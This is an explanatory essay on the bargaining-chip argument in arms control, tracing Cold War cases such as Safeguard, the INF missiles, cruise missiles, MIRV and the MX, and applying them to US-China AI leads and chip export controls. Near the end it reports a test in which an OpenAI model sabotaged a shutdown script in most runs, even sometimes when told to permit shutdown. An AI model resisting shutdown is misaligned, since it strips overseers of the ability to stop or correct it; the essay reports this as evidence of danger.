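# The arms-control bargaining chip argument, from Cold War missiles to military AI and AI chip export controls

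## How a bargaining chip is supposed to work, and the Cold War successes claimed for it

In arms control, a bargaining chip is a weapon, programme or restriction that a government builds, keeps or imposes at least partly so that it can later give it up for a concession. The argument for bargaining chips is that a rival will not sign a treaty it gains nothing from, so a government that wants limits on some weapon should first acquire something the rival would make concessions to remove. American officials argued this way for missile defences in 1969, and NATO used the same reasoning in its 1979 plans for new missiles in Europe. Versions of the argument now appear in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where some want the United States to gain a lead over China before it negotiates limits, and others see restrictions on trade in computer hardware as something to exchange for concessions.

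The practice is older than the phrase. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, the United States abandoned a huge shipbuilding programme, begun during the First World War, in return for naval restraint by other powers. Richard Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, gives that example and warns that "bargaining chip" is "a label, not a precise concept". Hayes applies it to any forces that a state develops, deploys or maintains for use in negotiations. This covers two different cases. A government may want a weapon only for trading and be ready to cancel it if the talks ended, or it may want the weapon anyway but be willing to give it up for the right concessions. Officials seldom admit to wanting a weapon only for trading.

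People also use "bargaining chip" for a restriction that a government imposes in order to lift it later. The current example is export controls, which forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a government licence to do so. The United States applies them to AI chips, the processors that companies use to train or run large AI models, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, and some people think China might make concessions to have those controls relaxed. A government can impose a restriction without building anything and can reimpose it after lifting it, but the country's own exporters lose sales while it lasts.

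### The conditions for a trade

Let *v* be the future value to the owner of keeping the weapon, minus the cost still to be paid. Money already spent does not count toward *v*, because no decision can recover it. Let *c* be the value of the rival's concession to the same owner.

If *v* is below zero, the owner would do better to cancel the weapon whatever the rival does, and a rival who knows this can wait. The threat to build is therefore credible only if *v* is above zero. If *v* is above *c*, the owner prefers the weapon to the concession and will not trade. A trade therefore requires *v* to be between zero and *c*. The rival must also lose more from the weapon than from the concession, or it will not agree.

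An example with invented numbers shows how narrow this can be. A weapon costs 10 to build and is worth 8 once built, and the rival's concession is worth 7. Before any spending, *v* is 8 − 10 = −2, so the threat to build is a bluff. After the owner has spent 4, finishing the weapon costs 6 more, so *v* is 8 − 6 = 2. The owner would now finish the weapon if the talks failed, but would still prefer the concession, and trading would net 7 − 4 = 3. Once the owner has spent all 10, *v* is 8, more than the 7 the concession is worth, so the owner keeps the weapon and ends up with 8 − 10 = −2.

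On these figures, the threat becomes credible when spending passes 2, and a trade becomes impossible when spending passes 9. Delay between those points reduces the profit from a trade. A deal made after the owner has spent more than 7 loses money, though it is still better than finishing the weapon. There may also be no deal at all. If *p* is the chance of a trade when spending stands at 4, starting the programme yields 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* exceeds 40%.

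The calculation changes if the owner wants the weapon anyway. Suppose the finished weapon were worth 12 instead of 8. The threat to build it would be credible before any money was spent, and the owner would still come out 2 ahead if talks failed. But *v* would exceed the value of the concession once spending passed 5, so the owner would stop being willing to trade much sooner. Wanting the weapon more makes the threat more credible but the owner less willing to give the weapon up. Most disputes about particular weapons stem from this tradeoff.

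An owner whose *v* is low has a strong incentive to pretend that it is high. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining*, separates deceiving the other party about the facts, as when a buyer lies about income, from purely tactical fooling. A government that only claims to want a weapon is deceiving others about the facts, while one that has spent the first 4 has changed them. Hayes writes that the strategy requires steady research, development and testing, a public case for the weapon's military necessity, and no visible wavering. Hayes also thought this was the strategy's weak point, because the public case wins supporters for the weapon at home.

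### Cooper and the dual-track strategy

Governments have usually pursued such trades through a dual-track strategy, in which they arm while offering a treaty that would limit or remove the same weapons. The fullest modern case for this strategy is David Cooper's *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (2025), a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a defence think tank. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, starts from the premise that neither superpower ever negotiated out of goodwill, and that each would have preferred nuclear superiority to a negotiated balance if it had thought it could achieve it. Arming is meant to persuade the rival that the race will end in a stalemate, which a treaty could provide at less cost and risk. The build-up should therefore be limited, and Cooper accepts that an American drive for outright superiority would make agreement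 almost impossible.

Some of Cooper's best evidence concerns a nuclear freeze. In the late 1960s the United States was ahead in nuclear forces, and President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed that both countries freeze their forces and give up missile defences. Moscow, which was catching up, refused and proposed cuts to equal, lower levels, with defences left out. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had, by Cooper's estimate, pulled ahead, and the two governments had swapped positions. Moscow favoured a freeze, while Ronald Reagan's administration opposed one and called for cuts to equal, lower levels, with defences left out. Cooper concedes that this sketch ignores domestic politics, differences in force structure and other factors. Even so, it is hard to find a principle that either government held to throughout.

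### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to shoot down incoming missiles. The obvious response is to build more missiles and overwhelm it, so negotiators came to treat limits on defence and limits on offence as a pair.

Johnson himself tried and failed to get talks on limits started in June 1967, when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. He asked repeatedly when and where Defense Secretary Robert McNamara could meet Soviet representatives to begin. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* says Johnson told Kosygin over lunch that he had held off authorising full ABM development to give talks a chance. Kosygin named no date. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official summary of the exchanges, records that he objected to discussing defences apart from offensive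 weapons and, when Johnson replied that he meant both, saw little prospect of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

Advocates of the bargaining chip treat Glassboro as the control case, because Washington offered restraint there and got nothing for it. That reading is fair up to a point, but Kosygin insisted on discussing Vietnam, so it is hard to know whether a half-built American system would have produced a date for talks either.

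The Johnson administration then changed course and moved ahead with Sentinel, an ABM system to protect cities, and with MIRV (several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target), which could overwhelm Soviet defences. In 1969 President Richard Nixon turned Sentinel into Safeguard, with 12 planned sites and a new emphasis on guarding American missile fields. Cameron found in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that Nixon wanted as many programmes as possible under way to bargain with, and saw ABM money from Congress as leverage to halt the Soviet offensive build-up. Leverage means whatever makes a rival worse off without an agreement than with one. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze, calls leverage the primary purpose of Safeguard. The declassified papers that Burr (2001) collected in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* suggest more mixed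 motives. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, also wanted a thin defence against accidental or small attacks, and in May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest".

Congress nearly stopped Safeguard in August 1969, when the Senate split evenly and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the programme's favour. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki that November. A State Department paper of January 1970 expressed the credibility condition when it explained the stakes of the next vote: if Moscow saw little likelihood of Safeguard going ahead, its incentive to accept limits on ABMs might shrink "almost to the vanishing point".

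By then, Safeguard had little apparent military value. In January 1971 two of Kissinger's aides passed on an estimate that only about 10 more Minuteman missiles would survive with four sites than with no defence, against the worst threat expected for 1979. That August Kissinger admitted privately that he had "no military rationale" for the sites at missile fields. He kept them because the administration had asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on Moscow.

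The bargaining was clumsy. In April 1970 the American delegation offered a limit of one site each, around the two capitals. Burr suspects that the White House expected a refusal, which would have helped it persuade Congress to approve more sites. The Soviet delegation accepted, and the United States spent the following year trying to replace its own offer, proposing four American sites against one Soviet site, then three, then two.

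According to the State Department's summary, the ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, allowed each country two missile-defence sites, one to protect its capital and one to protect a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. Alongside the treaty, the two countries agreed to freeze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers for five years. The United States had no plans to build more, so the freeze mainly constrained the Soviet Union.

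The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office acknowledge that full Safeguard could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances", and that even the four-site version tended to attract support only as a bargaining chip. On this account, Washington gave up a system it was never going to get, and in return capped Soviet defences and stopped the growth in Soviet land-based launchers. That would be an excellent trade for the United States, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory. Soviet diplomats could follow the debate in Congress as well as anyone, and a rival who expects a cancellation should wait for it. The most likely explanation is that Moscow could not be sure the system would be cancelled. Safeguard had survived in the Senate, construction had begun, and the United States might yet have expanded it.

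### The missiles in Europe and the INF Treaty

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could hit NATO countries in Europe from Soviet soil. The Soviet Union and its allies had stronger conventional forces in Europe, so NATO relied on threatening to stop an invasion with short-range nuclear weapons. With the SS-20, Moscow could answer such a strike by destroying targets across western Europe. The American weapons based there could not reach Soviet territory, so Washington would then have had to choose between backing down and firing its intercontinental missiles, which would have invited retaliation against the United States. West Germany and other allies doubted that an American president would take that risk.

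NATO ministers responded on 12 December 1979 with the decision that gave the dual-track strategy its name. They would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles, 572 in all, while seeking an arms control agreement. NATO's communiqué called these "two parallel and complementary approaches". Deployment would not begin until 1983, which left almost four years to negotiate a treaty that might make it unnecessary.

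Talks began in November 1981. Reagan proposed the zero option, under which the United States would deploy none of the new missiles if the Soviet Union eliminated its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s (FAS, *Nitze on INF Terminology*). The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares NATO's position to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds", since the Soviet missiles existed and the American ones did not. Every country due to host the new missiles faced an election before they arrived. Soviet leaders treated the threat as a bluff, betting that at least one government would back out. This was a reasonable bet given the size of the protests in western Europe.

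The first American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of both the talks on intermediate-range forces (INF) and the parallel START talks on long-range weapons. For more than a year, NATO's dual-track strategy produced more missiles and no negotiations. In January 1985 the two foreign ministers, Andrei Gromyko and George Shultz, agreed to restart talks. The INF Treaty of 1987 gave the United States its zero option by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Within three years of the treaty's entry into force, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to Brookings (2016). ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) gives the split as 846 American missiles and 1,846 Soviet ones.

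Officials who worked on the treaty firmly credit the deployments. Elaine Bunn, who took part in the INF negotiations from Washington, told Cooper that they were "absolutely essential". Ronald Lehman, then on the National Security Council staff, recalled the Soviets becoming serious in 1985, even before Mikhail Gorbachev took power that March. Stephan Kieninger, writing on Shultz's diplomacy, also treats the 1983 deployment as a signal of strength. These are mostly the memories of people defending their own work, and other historians, including Vigil (2014) in *Elusive Equality*, give more weight to Gorbachev's ideas and concessions.

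The INF case differs from the illustration above, in which the owner kept a weapon once it was finished. By 1985 NATO's missiles were largely in place and most of the money had been spent, yet the United States still traded them away. NATO wanted Pershing IIs and cruise missiles chiefly because the SS-20s existed, so a Soviet offer to scrap the SS-20s both raised the value of a deal and lowered the value of keeping the American missiles. A weapon that exists to offset one particular enemy weapon can therefore stay tradeable even after its owner has paid for it. If it has other uses, the owner still has a reason to keep it. The ABM Treaty also exchanged like for like in its limits on defences.

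Cooper also counts the 1991 START treaty as a success, with the MX missile among the bargaining chips, and calls the Cold War record "compelling circumstantial evidence". He applies that record to the present, arguing that since the early 2010s the United States has held its arsenal steady and asked for talks while Russia and China have kept building. He would add 25 to 50 warheads to existing American missiles on New START's expiry in February 2026, continue work on a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines, and offer Russia and China a treaty with equal limits for all three countries.

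Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than the United States, is in something like the Soviet position of 1979. China's position is much closer to that of the Soviet Union at the time of Glassboro, when it was behind and gaining, and the Chinese government has said it will join nuclear talks only when it reaches parity with the United States and Russia. The Soviet Union became more willing to negotiate only as it neared parity, but by then the United States had also begun its own build-up, so it is unclear from the ABM case which change brought the Soviets to the table. If it was mainly parity, a modest American build-up would mean that China had to build more weapons before it was ready to talk.

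## Cold War bargaining chips that were kept: cruise missiles, MIRV and the MX

Most of the weapons that American officials defended as bargaining chips ended up in the arsenal. In The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* (December 1982), a writer who had been involved in arms talks wrote that supporters had at some point called virtually every strategic weapon the Pentagon proposed during the SALT decade a bargaining chip. The United States later deployed all of them in quantity except the ABM system, which had also met extraordinarily strong opposition in Congress and among the public.

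So Washington traded Safeguard, the system Moscow had most reason to doubt it would build. Stronger support would have made the threat to build it more credible, but a large majority that wanted missile defences for their own sake might have refused to let the negotiators give them up. Safeguard's narrow win in the Senate, which nobody could have planned, was probably the best result for bargaining.

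### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet with a warhead. The American model of the 1970s was about 20 feet long and slim enough to fit in a submarine's torpedo tube. It flew below 200 feet, showed up on radar about as clearly as a seagull, and corrected its course by comparing the ground beneath it with a stored contour map. Huisken (1980) gives these details in *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control*, which also follows the weapon through the SALT negotiations.

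The Pentagon proposed the cruise missile in June 1972, within a month of the signing of the SALT I agreements, which did not restrict it. Huisken holds Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, mainly responsible, and thinks neither had a convincing rationale. Bargaining was part of the motive, because the Soviet Union had refused early in SALT I to discuss its own naval cruise missiles, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had something comparable.

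Henry Kissinger supported cruise missiles early. Michael Krepon's *Cruise Missiles* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) quotes William Clements, a senior Pentagon official, who remembered describing the new technology at a National Security Council meeting and getting Kissinger's approval to go ahead. According to *The risky race for bargaining chips* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1983), Kissinger wanted the air-launched version as a bargaining chip more than the Air Force wanted it as a weapon. The Air Force preferred a new bomber, the B-1.

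For two years, the United States gained nothing in negotiations from the cruise missile. Huisken suspects that Moscow saw it as a bargaining chip and chose not to respond. Then in May 1974 a Soviet military newspaper concluded that the American plans were "by no means just talk", and by early 1975 Soviet negotiators were clearly worried. But the Pentagon was discovering the missile's merits at about the same time, which made it harder for Kissinger to bargain it away. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger resisted limits in 1975 because he saw a large role for cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Several European allies were also interested in the missile.

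Kissinger came close to a trade in Moscow in January 1976. The deal would reportedly have banned sea-launched cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres and limited air-launched ones to 2,500 kilometres. Any bomber carrying the air-launched missiles would have counted against the ceiling on missiles with MIRV. According to Huisken's reconstruction, Kissinger accepted this package subject to approval at home, where the Defense Department and others attacked it. Washington then proposed leaving cruise missiles to a later round of talks. Electoral politics was also an obstacle, because President Gerald Ford was facing a challenge for the Republican nomination from Ronald Reagan, who was campaigning on the Soviet threat.

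President Jimmy Carter later cancelled the B-1 and made air-launched cruise missiles a central part of the bomber force. By the end of 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles. The Soviet Union was testing its own air-launched cruise missile by early 1979, after a decision that Huisken dates to 1975 or 1976.

The cruise missile is the critics' best case, because the military had little use for it at first and the outline of a deal existed. But the INF Treaty later eliminated the ground-launched version. Krepon adds that conventionally armed cruise missiles proved much more useful than nuclear ones and helped turn the Pentagon's interest away from nuclear weapons. The officials who blocked the 1976 package may have been right about the missile's value, even if they ruined it as a bargaining chip.

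### MIRV

Negotiators had only a short time in which they could have banned MIRV, because each country had limited means of verifying that the other kept an agreement. The SALT I agreements provided for no inspectors, so each country relied on its own satellites, radars and other equipment. With these it could find a missile silo but could not determine how many warheads the missile inside carried.

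Flight tests were easier to monitor, since a missile releasing several warheads towards separate targets behaves differently from one releasing a single warhead. No military would rely on such a complicated device without testing it, so a ban on testing before the tests took place would have worked as a ban on the weapon. Once the United States had tested MIRVs, it could have put them on its missiles without Moscow being able to tell, and Hayes gives this as the reason the Soviet Union would no longer accept a ban. Stopping all tests then would also have left only the Americans with a proven design.

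The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970, during the SALT I talks. The ABM Treaty soon removed their original justification by keeping Soviet missile defences small. Scoville (1977), a former CIA and arms control official, writes in the conference paper *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* that the Defense Department then defended MIRV as a way to persuade Moscow to agree to a ban. The Soviet Union tested its first MIRV in August 1973. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, agreed that each country could have up to 1,320 missiles with MIRVs. By Scoville's account, the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any, so the ceiling allowed a large Soviet buildup.

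The Vladivostok terms dealt with the verification problem by counting every deployed missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as carrying them. This was sufficient for a ceiling, but a ban on the same basis would have meant scrapping whole classes of missile. Cruise missiles were even harder to verify, because neither their appearance nor their test flights reliably indicated their range or type of warhead.

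Soviet land-based missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more weight, so MIRV eventually helped the Soviet Union threaten American missiles in their silos. Cooper nonetheless counts MIRV among the programmes that led Moscow to negotiate seriously over missile defences. If that is right, MIRV gave Washington leverage for the ABM Treaty even though Washington never gave it up. The drawback was that the Soviet Union had a force with the same technology about five years later, and the Pentagon then wanted a new missile to deal with that force.

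### The MX and Midgetman

The new missile was the MX, later named Peacekeeper. Ronald Zwart, writing shortly before the first missiles entered service in 1986, dates the idea to the early 1970s. The MX was supposed to destroy hardened Soviet targets quickly, from a base that could survive an attack. The Air Force had the missile long before anyone found an acceptable base for it.

In March 1977 the Carter administration offered to give up the MX if the Soviet Union gave up its mobile SS-16, as part of a package with much lower ceilings on other weapons. The Soviet government angrily rejected the package, mainly because it departed from what the two countries had agreed at Vladivostok.

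Reagan wanted 100 MX missiles. *The Logic of Nuclear Escalation* describes a letter in which he urged senators to fund them, along with 100 B-1 bombers and thousands of cruise missiles, and says Senate leaders echoed the bargaining chip argument. The Press' *MX an N-bargaining chip?* (1982) put the cost of the MX at $30 billion or more before inflation. In December 1982 Congress held up the production money but did not end the programme. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had previously lost a vote on a major weapon. After the vote, one member of the House called the bargaining chip rationale "the only decent argument the administration has".

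A presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft rescued the MX in 1983. The commission accepted that a vulnerable missile could be destabilising, but recommended putting the MX in ordinary silos, partly because this might persuade the Soviet Union to cut its heavy missiles. It also proposed a smaller mobile missile, Midgetman, for the 1990s. Sojourners, a Christian magazine that opposed the MX, pointed out that the MX would have about five years of use before Midgetman arrived. Reagan made the bargaining case himself in May 1983 in a Washington Post article, "The MX: A Key to Arms Reduction", and both houses of Congress voted the same week to release money for flight tests. Congress lost patience in 1985 and capped the number in silos at 50, all of which the Air Force deployed.

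Whether the MX ever worked as a bargaining chip is disputed. Amy Woolf, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, says it "never really served" as one. In *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, Woolf (2020) writes that there is no evidence the Reagan administration meant to cancel the missile, and that the 1991 START treaty did not restrain it. Cooper replies that START limited heavy and mobile missiles, and that as a result the United States cut back MX production, cancelled a plan to base the missile on trains, and cancelled Midgetman before deploying it.

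Cooper's claim about production is weak, since Congress had imposed its cap six years before START. The claim about the mobile missiles is more plausible, because the United States had not yet deployed them and they were meant to counter Soviet mobile missiles, which the treaty limited. But the Soviet Union collapsed within months of signing START, which gave the United States another reason to drop its mobile missiles.

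START also halved the number of warheads on the SS-18, the Soviet heavy missile that most worried American planners, while the United States kept its MX missiles. A supporter could call that a better result than a trade. The trade came in 1993, when the two countries agreed in START II to eliminate both missiles. By then, Woolf says, the Pentagon had lost interest in the MX. START II never took effect, and Russia kept the SS-18, but the United States had still retired the MX by 2005.

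### How lock-in works

Lock-in is the process by which a government becomes unwilling to trade away a weapons programme it had justified as a bargaining chip. It starts when the government funds the weapon and argues for it in public to make the threat credible.

The spending and the speeches create supporters. Hayes describes civilian and military groups whose careers become tied to a programme, and a wider circle of officials and scholars who are convinced by the public case. Contractors have money at stake, and officers write the weapon into their war plans. Hayes thought this was just as true of old weapons, because a government that wants something in return for an obsolete bomber has to keep finding new reasons why it is indispensable. By 1977 the tactic was familiar enough that Political Science Quarterly published an article on it, "The Bargaining Chip and SALT", by Robert Bresler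 and Robert Gray.

The financial case for keeping the weapon also grows, because money already spent no longer counts against it and new uses make it look more valuable. In the earlier invented example, a trade remained possible until spending passed 9. If supporters find uses that raise the finished weapon's value from 8 to 10, the owner stops being willing to trade once spending passes 7. Ignoring past spending is sound accounting, but the new uses are harder to judge. Some are real, as with the conventional cruise missile, while supporters propose others mainly to protect a budget.

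Meanwhile the rival develops its own programmes, which have their own supporters. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, studied Moscow's response to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence research programme that Reagan announced in 1983 and critics called Star Wars. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) draws on the papers of a senior Soviet defence adviser and finds that Soviet industry used SDI to win money for itself. An official Soviet commission thought even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000, but the leadership still approved two enormous research programmes in July 1985. Many of the projects predated SDI, and industry added almost every Soviet space launcher and satellite to the list, including the Mir space station.

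The same papers also describe a case in which lock-in failed. In 1985 one of the industry's priorities was Skif, an anti-satellite laser it hoped to put in orbit. Skif had powerful backers, but after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 Soviet leaders came to see it as an obstacle to an arms agreement, which they wanted more than the laser. They cancelled the weapons experiments planned for its first flight, the spacecraft failed to reach orbit in May 1987, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

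### Equality plus bargaining chips

Hayes's 1974 paper argues that bargaining chips will prevent cuts if a government also insists on equal forces, as the United States did in both SALT and the talks on troops in Europe.

Suppose two countries each have forces of size *F*, and neither will accept a smaller force than the other's. The first adds a bargaining chip of size *B*. The second won't give up part of *F* in exchange for *B*, because that would leave it with the smaller force, so it acquires a *B* of its own. If the two then trade away their chips, both are back at *F*. If the talks fail, both have *F* + *B*, and if the agreement leaves something out, as SALT I left out MIRV, they finish somewhere in between. Nothing in this process pushes either country below *F*. Hayes's example of an empty trade is the 1974 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a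 second ABM site that neither had plans to build.

The argument explains the 1970s well, but Hayes called the combination of demanding equality and using new weapons as leverage "sufficient" to prevent reductions. In START, Washington later did both and still got deep cuts. The INF Treaty is a less direct test because the two countries' missile forces were unequal to begin with. Hayes's model also ignores that a government may want smaller forces for its own reasons, such as saving money.

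Hayes still wanted reductions, but proposed that the United States seek them by retiring something it could spare, such as its B-52 bombers, and publicly challenging the Soviet Union to respond. Scoville offers two precedents. President John Kennedy stopped atmospheric nuclear tests and had a treaty banning them two months later, and Nixon halted the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before an international convention banned such weapons. Both efforts succeeded, though Scoville concedes that the two superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground and carried out more of them than before. Johnson's restraint before Glassboro, however, did not lead to an agreement.

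### Did the weapons bring about the treaties?

Some critics made predictions that proved wrong. In January 1984, after American missiles had begun arriving in Europe and Soviet negotiators had left Geneva, The Christian Science Monitor's *Euromissiles as bargaining chips?* argued that weapons acquired for bargaining delay talks, harden the rival's position and stay in the arsenal permanently. The INF Treaty, signed less than four years later, eliminated those missiles.

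Woolf objects that advocates of bargaining chips tend to start with a successful treaty, look back for earlier military spending and assume that the spending led to the treaty. The timing of START does not fit this account well. American defence spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, but the talks only began to make progress in 1986, after the increases had stalled. They then took until 1991, partly because negotiators had to work out limits and counting rules for all the new American weapons. Woolf thinks Mikhail Gorbachev's desire to reform the Soviet Union mattered at least as much as the build-up.

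Cooper replies that Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain the ABM Treaty of 1972 or the January 1985 agreement to resume talks, because both came before he took power. Cooper adds that the cost of the arms race may have helped bring Gorbachev to power, and that Woolf's focus on spending misses the psychological effect of SDI and the missiles in Europe. Cooper accepts that other influences matter but thinks there is "too much coincidence" to dismiss.

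Podvig found that the Soviet Union returned to the talks in January 1985 without significantly changing its 1983 positions, so its return is weaker evidence than it seems. The concessions that produced the INF Treaty came between October 1986 and mid-1987, when Gorbachev was in charge. Cooper presents his suggestion about Gorbachev's rise only as a possibility, although the chief American START negotiator told Cooper that his Soviet counterpart had privately admitted to economic worries. The ABM Treaty supports Cooper's case better, because a change of Soviet leader played no part in it. Woolf counters that Moscow may have had its own doubts about the cost and feasibility of missile defences.

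Podvig's evidence is most damaging to the claims for SDI. He concludes that the programme complicated arms control, because Soviet officials believed they could not reduce their missiles without first limiting American defences. They became more willing to make cuts once their engineers had found cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and faster-burning rockets, and by late 1987 they had effectively dropped their objections to SDI. The Soviet Union moved towards agreement as it grew less afraid of the programme, the opposite of what the bargaining chip argument predicts.

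The evidence from SDI does not settle whether the Pershing II worked as a bargaining chip. Unlike SDI, the Pershing II was a working weapon that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. No countermeasure on Podvig's list would have removed it from West Germany, so the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20s for a treaty that did.

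## Gaining a lead in AI before negotiating limits on it

The United States is ahead of China in AI, and some American analysts want to use that lead much as NATO used its missiles in 1983. Chris McGuire describes a way to do this in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Donald Trump's first term and led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's White House. He estimates the lead at eight months and wants to extend it to eighteen or twenty-four before seeking an agreement.

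He thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind than about a terrorist using a model to make a biological weapon. He argues that they believe they can close an eight-month gap, so they will refuse any limit that might stop them and would probably break one they signed. If the gap were wide and growing, American AI would itself look like a threat to China, and Beijing might then make concessions to get even "modest constraints" on it.

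McGuire would use export controls to widen the American lead over China. He expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Chinese developers therefore depend on AI chips that they buy, smuggle or rent through the cloud, or that Chinese factories make with American technology. He would close all of these routes while talking to China only about safety, not export controls.

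Under this plan the United States would keep its lead in AI. It would accept some limits on its own AI in return for limits on China's, and use its better models to catch and punish cheating. The bargaining chip would be the freedom it gave up, while its lead would give it leverage and the means to enforce the agreement. The United States offered more in the INF Treaty, under which it gave up every missile in the banned class. China would have to sign while the United States stayed far ahead. McGuire also says that any agreement reached today would be "impossible to verify", and he does not explain how a better model would let Washington see inside a Chinese data centre.

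Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had similarly proposed in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that once the United States was clearly going to win the race, it should offer China a deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a milder plan the same year. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) explains that democracies would first secure a lead and then use the benefits of AI to persuade autocracies not to attack them. Sharing benefits is easier than accepting limits, because a country can share a new medicine without slowing its own research.

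A government or company can also want a lead without intending to trade it. In 2026 Anthropic hoped that democracies would gain "a commanding lead by 2028", which would avoid "a destabilizing neck-and-neck race". In November of that year, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, said American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the lead is a defence, giving it up makes the country less safe, whatever it gets in return.

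Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), want Washington to negotiate on military AI from a position of strength, but they don't offer to trade any programme. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) proposes talks on problems such as a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships, to promote responsible behaviour "rather than constrain U.S. capabilities". McGuire doubts that the US or China would give up AI in any military role except the decision to use nuclear weapons. If he is right, a government that built an autonomous weapon as a bargaining chip would probably keep it, as the Pentagon kept the cruise missile.

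### Objections from two directions

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any such trade. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because the courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it, so the treaty would restrain only the United States. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the poor Soviet record on arms control, and recommend denying China as much technology as possible while the United States and its allies develop AI as fast as they can.

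The Soviet record is more mixed than that. Moscow did destroy the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, though Washington later accused Russia of breaking the treaty and withdrew in 2019. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's control over key technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. A shrinking lead is worth most in a negotiation early on, and a government that never trades it may end up with neither the lead nor an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that the agreement was never worth having, so the dispute is over whether anyone could verify it.

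The physicist Max Tegmark opposes the strategy for nearly the opposite reason. He worries that a race for leverage brings forward the dangerous systems that the agreement is supposed to prevent. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he calls the plan to win first "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's geopolitical preferences.

Waiting for an 18-month lead before negotiating would mean negotiating over much more powerful systems than today's. If Chinese AI stopped improving altogether, an eight-month lead would take another 10 months to grow to 18. If China kept improving at half the American pace, it would take 20 months. McGuire writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months. At that rate, the best American models would be roughly 6 times as capable after 10 months and 32 times as capable after 20, though these multiples are crude.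 In the meantime, an American company might discover that it could not safely go any further, and Washington would then need the cooperation of a government it had spent years trying to hold back.

In McGuire's defence, his plan widens the lead mainly by slowing China, which need not speed up American research. A longer lead could give American companies room to slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that his company had slowed development before and would do so again, as Roytburg reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). But American companies also compete with each other, and a longer lead over China would not reduce that competition.

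The delay matters only if a useful agreement is available sooner. Amodei seemed to think one was. At the same Security Council meeting, he proposed starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building systems to verify them. McGuire accepts that the United States and China share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, so the case for waiting is weaker for an agreement on biological weapons than for limits on the most advanced models.

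Dodge and Hochberg also take the danger seriously. They cite a 2025 Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs. Yet Dodge and Hochberg conclude that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". That offers little reassurance if the better AI also resists being shut down.

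### Does a country that is behind want limits?

McGuire expects China to accept limits once it is far behind. Dodge and Hochberg think China already wants limits, because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else. But the Soviet Union was behind when Kosygin declined at Glassboro to name a date for talks, and China refuses to hold nuclear talks until it reaches parity.

Which country an agreement favors depends on its terms. A freeze preserves the existing gap, so a country that is catching up, as the Soviet Union was in the late 1960s, has the most to lose from it. The country behind benefits from rules that slow only the leader, or from rules that it expects to break. The agreement McGuire has in mind would leave the United States well ahead, so it resembles the freeze that Moscow refused. He is betting that by the time of the agreement, China would no longer expect to catch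 up.

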